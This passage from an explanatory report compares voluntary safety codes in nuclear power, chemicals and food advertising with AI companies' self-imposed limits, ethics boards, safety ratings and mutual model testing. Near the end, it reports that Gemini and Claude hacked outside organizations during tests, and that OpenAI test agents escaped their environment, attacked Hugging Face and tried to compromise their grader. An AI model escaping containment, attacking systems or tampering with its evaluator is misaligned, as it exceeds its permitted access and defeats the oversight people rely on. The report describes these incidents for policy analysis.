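The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO relied on the NRC. INPO had pressed the plant's owner to improve for years, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the company's management, and its chairman and president left in 1988.

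In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox, Rees also saw that INPO had advantages over Responsible Care. It dealt with fewer companies, regulation protected most of them from competition, and it could rely on the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." His conclusions come from close study of one organization and leave open how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

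David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, measured the improvement at 47 reactors that were running before the accident. They looked at unplanned outages, most of which begin with a scram, an emergency shutdown that strains the equipment and can lead to other failures. Yearly outage counts can mislead because a reactor can't have an unplanned outage during the months it is shut down for repair. The researchers therefore used 5,349 periods of continuous operation to estimate the risk of an unplanned outage at each moment after a restart. They adjusted for the time since the last refueling and the length of the previous shutdown, both of which affect the risk.

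Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. Risk fell by a statistically significant amount at 27 reactors and did not rise significantly at any. Most of the improvement was at reactors that had been worse than average before the accident. Peach Bottom's two reactors were among those with no significant change. American reactors became more reliable, but this doesn't show that INPO was the reason.

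### Other explanations for safer reactors

Regulation is the most obvious rival explanation. The NRC's own plan, introduced in 1980, required better training and redesigned control rooms. The agency then increased its inspections, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. David and colleagues say the NRC led the whole effort. INPO and the NRC both wanted fewer scrams and better-trained operators, and together they had a large effect on training. American utilities went from 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 to 71 by 1988, but nobody can say which organization was responsible for any given one.

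The timing of the improvement doesn't show which organization caused it. Most of it came after 1985, which fits the slow effect of better training, for which both organizations were responsible, but also fits the threat of long closures, which came only from the NRC.

Chance explains some of the progress at the worst reactors, since a plant will often do better after an unusually bad few years. But it can't explain why the average risk across all the reactors fell by half. Operators' growing experience may also have contributed, because David and colleagues allowed for the troubles of a reactor's first year but not for later learning. Reactors in Japan had far fewer unplanned shutdowns than American ones in the mid-1980s, so a body like INPO is evidently not the only way to run reactors reliably.

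Utilities also had a financial interest in safety. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reports that Jeff Place, an INPO executive, puts the cost of recovering from even a very simple scram (an emergency reactor shutdown) at roughly $10 million. Camacho also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. As with chemical accidents, the utilities' interests largely coincided with the public's, so INPO had to show companies how to do something profitable. Place himself gives utility staff most of the credit for the improvement in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

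A low rate of outages is also an imperfect sign of safety. Of the 47 reactors in the study, the one with the lowest risk of an unplanned outage before the accident was Unit 1 at Three Mile Island. The same company owned the reactor beside it, which melted. But other measures have improved too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reported that American plants had to use their safety systems about a tenth as often as 22 years earlier, and that workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its 1985 level.

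The system has had serious failures too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught the damage, and a second set of inspectors adds less protection if each group assumes the other will catch problems.

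Later evidence makes one of Rees's conditions, a lack of competition, look less important. Starting in 1999, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared reactors that changed hands with those that didn't, and found that safety did not get worse and on some measures improved. INPO and the NRC inspected both groups, so this doesn't show that competition would be harmless without those inspections. But it suggests that peer review can still work when companies compete, at least where an accident or a shutdown is very expensive for the owner.

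INPO probably helped, since it found problems, spread good practice and made executives pay attention, all plausible ways to reduce accidents. How much it helped is unknown and may remain so. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when an industry is concentrated, almost all its firms tend to join a code at once, which leaves no outsiders to compare with. That near-universal membership may also help make a code effective.

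### Reviews of many schemes

Combining results from many programs should show whether Responsible Care's record is typical. In *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2008), Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined earlier studies covering thousands of companies and found that participants had not improved more than non-participants. Programs in which members monitored themselves did worst. Combining studies doesn't remove the problem of self-selection, because the combined estimate inherits their weaknesses.

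*Reality Check* (2007), a set of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan collected by Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, reports somewhat better results. Most of the programs studied seemed to achieve something, but the gains were typically around 5 percent. Many were government programs that offered companies advice and publicity, so they are not a direct test of industry codes.

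The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British conservation charity, reviewed more than 150 schemes in *Using Regulation as a Last Resort?* (2015). It found that more than 80 percent did badly on at least one of three measures: how ambitious their targets were, whether they met them and how many companies took part. This test is demanding, since a scheme could include most of an industry, meet its targets and still fail because they were too modest. Still, a scheme with weak targets can't achieve much even if every company complies. The charity favors stronger regulation, but its complaint about weak targets matches what King and Lenox found in Responsible Care.

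Programs with outside audits have a mixed record. Auditors certify companies' management systems under the international standard ISO 14001, much as they now do under Responsible Care. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certified American facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Other researchers found no such link. It is unclear why ISO 14001 might have worked where Responsible Care's certificates did not, but companies that sought ISO 14001 early chose to be audited, whereas the chemical association's members had to accept an audit or leave.

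### Food advertising to children

In 2006 ten large American food and drink companies promised to change what they advertised to young children, and most said they would promote only healthier products. A program run by the Better Business Bureaus, which businesses fund, checked whether the companies kept their promises and reported that they nearly always did.

But at first each company decided which of its products counted as healthier, so a sugary cereal could qualify under its maker's own standard. The promises also covered only programs whose audience had a high enough share of children. A family show could fall outside the rules even if more children watched it than watched a cartoon, because so many adults watched it too.

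Sinead Galbraith-Emami and Tim Lobstein (2013) reviewed studies from several countries in *The impact of initiatives to limit the advertising of food and beverage products to children*. Reports sponsored by the industry showed very high compliance with voluntary codes, but independent scientific papers found that children still saw a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food. Both findings could be right, because the industry measured whether companies had followed their own rules, while the scientists measured what children saw.

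The rules became stricter after federal agencies proposed much tougher guidelines in 2011, which would themselves have been voluntary. Within months the companies announced a common nutrition standard to replace their separate ones. Adopting this milder standard helped them avoid the proposed guidelines, which the agencies never finished, partly because Congress obstructed them.

### Which conditions matter?

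The table compares these cases with the chemical distributors' code and with Britain's voluntary drug review.

| Scheme | Firms | Measurable targets | Outside checks | Sanctions | Threat of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1989–2001 | About 130 to 160 | Each member chose its own | Optional | Expulsion, never used | Strong after Bhopal | No fall in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
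| Responsible Care with certification, from 2005 | A minority of chemical companies | Still mostly members' own | Compulsory audits of management systems | Loss of membership | Law already covered much of the code | No further gain that researchers could detect |
| Chemical distributors | More than 120 | Required practices, not emission limits | Compulsory audits | At least 12 expulsions | Weak, with pressure mainly from suppliers | Members accepted audits, effect on leaks unknown |
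| INPO | All owners of nuclear plants | Yes, including unplanned shutdowns | Inspectors from other plants | Peer pressure, premiums, reports to the regulator | The NRC could close a plant | Large safety gains, INPO's share unknown |
| British drug review, 1964–71 | Members of two trade associations | No, a judgment on each drug | Expert committee | Ministers could warn doctors | Government was preparing a law | Few breaches, but some dangers missed |
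| Food advertising to children | Ten at first | Yes, but companies wrote them | The program's own staff | Expulsion | Weak until 2011 | High compliance, modest effect on what children saw |

The best-supported conclusion is that a code is unlikely to reduce a harm that is expensive to prevent if members check themselves and nobody punishes a breach. The two studies of Responsible Care's effect on pollution support this, as does the pooled evidence on self-monitoring. Weaker evidence suggests that even such a code can help when prevention is cheap and the company itself would pay for an accident. This evidence comes mainly from one study of chemical accidents, whose two estimates differ more than fourfold.

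Outside checks seem to help only if the inspector looks at the harm or at what people actually do. INPO's teams watch operators at work, while Responsible Care's auditors mostly confirm that a system exists. Nash reports that a group of 18 chemical manufacturers paid for extra inspections of how their distributors unloaded hazardous chemicals from trucks, because the standard audit would show only that a written procedure existed. The consortium of DNA suppliers has a similar weakness because it doesn't retest its members. This condition is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of programs.

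The evidence for sanctions is also suggestive. Lenox and Nash compared four American trade association programs in 2003 and found that a credible threat of expulsion seemed to keep heavy polluters from dominating a program. This finding concerns which companies join, and four programs are too few to separate the effect of sanctions from that of other differences between them. Expulsion also works only if membership is valuable. A distributor that loses its membership may lose its suppliers, but a chemical manufacturer can keep selling chemicals after leaving its association.

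Broader evidence suggests that voluntary codes work better with a regulator in the background. Short and Toffel's study found that American facilities kept their promises better under close inspection, and the experience of INPO and the British drug committee is consistent with this. The food companies' response in 2011 suggests that even mild government pressure can tighten a code. There is much less evidence that codes work better when few firms are involved. INPO had few members, but it also had a strong regulator, expert inspectors, insurance penalties and a shared fear of another accident, so we can't tell how well it would have done without any one of these. The food program had only ten members at first and still produced weak rules.

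The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill wanted the oil industry to create a body like INPO. The key idea, according to Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for the British rail industry, was that the body would supplement government regulation. Governments are often tempted to let a code replace their own inspectors. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of Responsible Care had fewer planned visits from federal workplace-safety inspectors than other companies did, and possibly more lenient ones. This may have been a sensible use of inspectors' time if the code made plants safer, but otherwise the companies gained relief they hadn't earned.

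The NRC is now taking a similar risk. Camacho reports that in 2026 it was planning to cut inspections at power plants, and that its chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the cuts partly on the grounds that the industry has a strong safety culture. Nieh also said INPO's reviews were far more intrusive than the NRC's. But only one of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactor designs had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and one adviser said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

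These changes could eventually let researchers answer the question left open from the 1980s. If established plants stay as safe with fewer federal inspections, INPO probably deserves more of the credit than David and colleagues could give it. If some new operators stay out, researchers will also be able to compare reactors inside and outside INPO, but only roughly, because the designs will differ so much. Reactor accidents are also rare, so finding the answer could take many years of data on near misses and unplanned shutdowns.

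## Have AI companies kept the limits they set for themselves?

Most AI companies' written safety promises are only a few years old, and no researcher has yet compared accidents at companies that have joined a safety code with accidents at those that haven't, as researchers did for chemical plants. For now, outsiders have to compare each company's promises with what it did later, especially once keeping them became expensive.

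Some companies break their promises. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI more capable than people, over four years. Ten months later it disbanded the team doing this research, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the team had never received anything close to its share. Other companies openly rewrite a promise before they have to keep it. This is more honest because it warns anyone relying on the promise, but it still frees the company to do what it once ruled out. A company can also follow the exact words of a promise while defeating its purpose, which critics find hard to prove because the company can show that it complied.

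### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to make eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

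*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company had a program for detecting employees who might steal model weights. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

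The 16 companies scored 52 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The companies averaged only 17 percent on securing model weights, and 11 of them scored zero on it.

These scores measure public disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but kept its precautions secret would have scored zero on weight security. It might have had a good reason for secrecy, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. But each of the three tests on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without putting their weights at risk. The 17 percent shows how little the public can check, rather than how easy the weights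 are to steal.

Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

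The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories scored an average of 69 percent, and the next eight about 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments, the same self-selection problem that affected research on the chemical industry's code. They didn't score any companies that had refused to sign, so they had no comparison group.

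Vague wording let companies keep their promises without achieving much. The companies had promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws in their systems. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta all ran such programs but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought even a program with many such exclusions arguably met the commitment. Transformer also cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. According to a whistleblower, the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI could still say it had kept its promise to test the model before release, but testing does little to limit a company if the results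 cannot delay a release.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google adopted its best-known moral limit in response to its own employees, thousands of whom protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google did not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms." That October, it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some required security certifications, so it may not have been able to win the whole contract even without the pledge.

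On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of products it would not make. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, in which Google promises to use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with international law and human rights, among other things. Google could approve a weapon under this procedure.

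Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the change to the company's AI principles in a blog post, saying that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. The company also argued in the post that democracies should lead in developing AI, according to Love, Solon and Alba (2025) in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that the new language is vague enough to allow military weapons and surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration.

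Rapid progress is a reason to revise a policy, but it doesn't explain why weapons had become acceptable. The argument about democracies does, but Google could have made it in 2018 too. One clear change since then was in how Google's rivals behaved. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defense agencies that November. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that once banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. By 2025, refusing military work would no longer have kept advanced AI out of military hands, but it would still have lost Google the contracts.

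### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would need. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures.

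Anthropic replaced this promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from the more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommended measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can contain the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one careless rival keeps up, although that is when outsiders would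 most want someone to slow down.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in a post announcing the change. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial of whether they could help someone make a weapon gave ambiguous results. American politics had also turned away from safety regulation. A single company might also be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against the most capable foreign intelligence agencies. In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the world might become less safe.

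This resembles the earlier example of five firms, in which one firm's restraint barely reduced the chance of disaster and the prize for winning meant that a firm holding back gave up a lot. But Anthropic goes further and argues that its restraint might do harm. That is plausible only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it and uses its position to make them safer. It also admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen," which means it withdrew the promise before it ever had to pause.

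The old policy did have some effect when complying was less burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says the cost was reasonable. As with DNA screening, the company could still sell its product with the safeguards in place, whereas a pause would have interrupted work that its future products depended on.

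Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast." People tie themselves to a mast because they expect to be tempted later. If a company can drop a limit when a rival gets close, it has only told the public what it expects to do. People who want a limit need a commitment that is harder to drop.

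In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outsiders must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, although none of Anthropic's models met that test in February. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks its rivals create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. These changes improve disclosure, but Anthropic can still rewrite the policy, and it had issued three further versions by the end of May.

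Critics disagreed about how much the public had lost. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, thought the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She also thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harm. Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, took the pause more seriously. It described a vicious cycle in which one company loosens its commitments and development speeds up, which gives the others more reason to loosen theirs.

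On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff after it "quietly weakened its safety pledges." They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The Center also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The Center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports that more than 1,000 people have signed. They include Nobel laureates, campaigners for a pause, and technologists who want AI to advance faster.

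Anthropic announced the February change with a long explanation, so "quietly" is a poor description of it. The charge about reputation is stronger, because the promise to pause helped to set Anthropic apart from its rivals for more than two years, and the company kept whatever trust and talent it had gained when it withdrew the promise. Its chief executive, Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because of one responsible practice or another. The number of signatures shows that distrust is widespread, but it isn't evidence about the company's conduct. At least one signatory, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, runs another AI company.

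In that essay, published twelve days after the statement, Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company alone would make that judgment.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Two days after publishing the weaker policy on pauses, Anthropic publicly held to a different limit by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The limit was narrow. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to put them on the government's classified networks. According to Outlook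 Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon*, officials still tried to get the limit lifted by threatening to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

In March the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August a federal court in California threw out one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this second designation is broader and does not require the supplier to be an adversary or to intend harm. The majority reasoned that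 the way Anthropic trained Claude could itself constrain military operations. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public views on AI safety. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the judges to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

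The refusal put at risk a $200 million contract that Anthropic had signed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can also order its contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. But Amodei argued in March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. When Anthropic went public in November, it raised more than $81 billion, about 400 times the value of the contract. Anthropic could not have known in February that the damage would be so limited. It accepted a serious risk to keep the restrictions, which makes this the clearest case of an AI company holding a moral limit under direct pressure.

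Anthropic probably found this limit easier to keep than the promise to pause because it could refuse one customer and keep selling to everyone else. During a long pause, it might have lost its place among the leading developers.

In other industries, British ministers and American nuclear regulators strengthened voluntary restraint by threatening companies that resisted it. In this dispute, the Pentagon instead punished a company for refusing to give up its voluntary limits. Seventeen former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that no company can keep its commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation." MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they expect the ruling to discourage other developers from adopting safeguards. Their prediction is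 plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by comparing the restrictions in other companies' military contracts before and after the ruling.

### Delays that outsiders cannot verify

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies also delayed some of their own work. OpenAI halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026). On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first long stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks "very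 substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because its share prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay, but it doesn't show how long Anthropic would have waited if a rival had been about to overtake it.

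Both companies were also courting investors, and experts told the Associated Press that talk of caution might appeal to investors before a share sale. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so it is hard to say whether the delay hurt Anthropic. Neither company had publicly promised these delays, and both can end them when they choose.

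### Ethics boards

Companies have also asked outsiders for ongoing advice on what to build. In March 2019, Google set up an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight members, who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google canceled the council after nine days, before it had met. If a company chooses the members by itself, no one shares the blame when people object to them.

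Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018, and for a time it worked well. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature at that time. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. The board had little warning and had never reviewed using them in schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

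The resignations probably achieved more than the vote had, because they were public and embarrassing, but members can resign only once. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. This didn't break Axon's promise, because the company had given up the product only for the time being, but most of the people who had argued for the limit were no longer there to object.

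Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, is more independent and more powerful, but its subject is narrower. It reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust, so it cannot simply stop members' salaries after an unwelcome ruling. Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to advice about its rules. It sometimes acts on that advice. In February 2024 the board criticized Meta's policy on manipulated video, and two months later Meta agreed to label more AI-made content. But in January 2025 Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board, which later called the changes hasty.

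| Board | Independence | Access to information | Power | When the company went its own way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Google chose the members and could dissolve it | Never tested | Advice only | Dissolved before giving any advice |
| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–22 | Outside experts appointed by Axon | Saw some products early, but had little notice of the school plan | Advice only | Nine members resigned and Axon paused the project |
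| Meta's Oversight Board, from 2020 | Funded through a trust, with Meta choosing the first chairs | Can question Meta, but in 2021 said it had not been "fully forthcoming" | Binding on individual posts, advice on rules | Published criticism and kept working |

None of these boards could stop a company from releasing a product. Geron's board, which advised on embryonic stem cells, could not either. Meta gave its board binding authority over decisions that each had very little effect on the company, while its managers still decided which AI models to build and release. Axon's board had the most influence over what a company sold, because it saw some plans early enough to object and its members were willing to resign.

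### What safety ratings can measure

Independent raters try to judge whole companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks outside experts to grade the leading developers. In July 2025, Anthropic received the highest marks from both the institute (a C+) and a second group, SaferAI (35 out of 100), according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). In December, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

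In the July 2026 edition, xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the method penalizes companies that publish their model weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for careful customers, but careless or malicious ones can remove controls just as easily.

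The institute isn't neutral, since its co-founder Max Tegmark signed the statement against Anthropic. Other safety groups may favor the company. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic's leaders are almost the only funders of AI safety work, and that this discourages researchers from criticizing the company. The center is also an interested party, and outsiders can't easily check its claim because American charities generally don't have to name their donors publicly.

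A bigger problem is that raters mostly see what companies choose to show them. They can read a safety policy, count published tests and notice when a company removes a promise from its website. They usually can't see unreleased models, internal security, or how managers respond when a test result could delay a launch. Companies may therefore earn good marks for thorough paperwork, as chemical companies did with their industry's certificates.

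A rating can miss incidents that a company has not disclosed. In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during tests of its hacking ability. Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, so the experts who graded Google for the July index could not have taken it into account. Anthropic announced on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organizations. The company had to go through 141,000 of its own test runs to find this out.

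Outside evaluators working inside the companies could see more of this. Anthropic has promised them the same kind of access employees have, and the White House accord of September 2026 encourages similar steps across the industry. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are letting evaluators in but giving them less access than promised, to protect trade secrets.

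## Can rival AI companies review each other's models and agree on limits?

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's released models, and six leading technology companies have promised the White House they will hire external auditors. Neither arrangement lets a rival or an auditor hold back a model. Several proposals from 2026 would go further, and failures in the companies' own tests have made those proposals more urgent.

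In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the U.S. government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

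### Competitors as testers

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, has suggested that competitors test each other's models. Competitors have the expertise and computers to do this well, and their rivalry gives them a strong reason to look for flaws. But it also makes their findings hard to trust. A company might exaggerate a flaw to delay a competing product, or use its access to learn how the competitor built the model. Companies that expect to test each other every few months might also go easy on each other. Rivalry is less of a problem among nuclear operators, who inspect one another's plants, because a bad report on one plant seldom wins customers for another.

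OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of mutual review in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models that the other was already selling, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or weapons, more readily than its own models did. It also found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, behaved as well as or better than Claude on most tests. OpenAI reported that Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so it made few mistakes but was often unhelpful.

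Each company published some results that favored the other, which slightly reduces the concern about bias. But no launch depended on the results, because customers were already using the models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have avoided testing unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators. Commercial secrecy is at least as likely a reason, since a tester who sees an unreleased model learns what a rival is about to sell. The exercise is good evidence that rivals can run useful tests on each other's products, but it provides little support for the idea that they would accept a rival's judgment about whether to launch.

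### A standards body like Wall Street's

A permanent reviewer would avoid some of these problems. Demis Hassabis proposed one in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, while still chief executive of Google DeepMind. The new body would set benchmarks, and any developer's model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test the models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

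Hassabis bases his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel those that break its rules. An expelled firm has to stop dealing with the public, so expulsion is a much greater threat than in an ordinary trade association.

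The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, and members can appeal penalties to it. This supervision may be legally necessary. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot use that much government power without supervision.

Without a similar law, an AI body could not make developers join. It could fine only developers that had agreed to pay, and a developer it expelled could keep selling its models.

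FINRA also failed to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud. His brokerage was a member, but he ran the fraud through an advisory business that FINRA said it had no authority to inspect. An AI review body that examined models only before release would have a similar gap. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal research model, so a review in the month before launch could have come too late.

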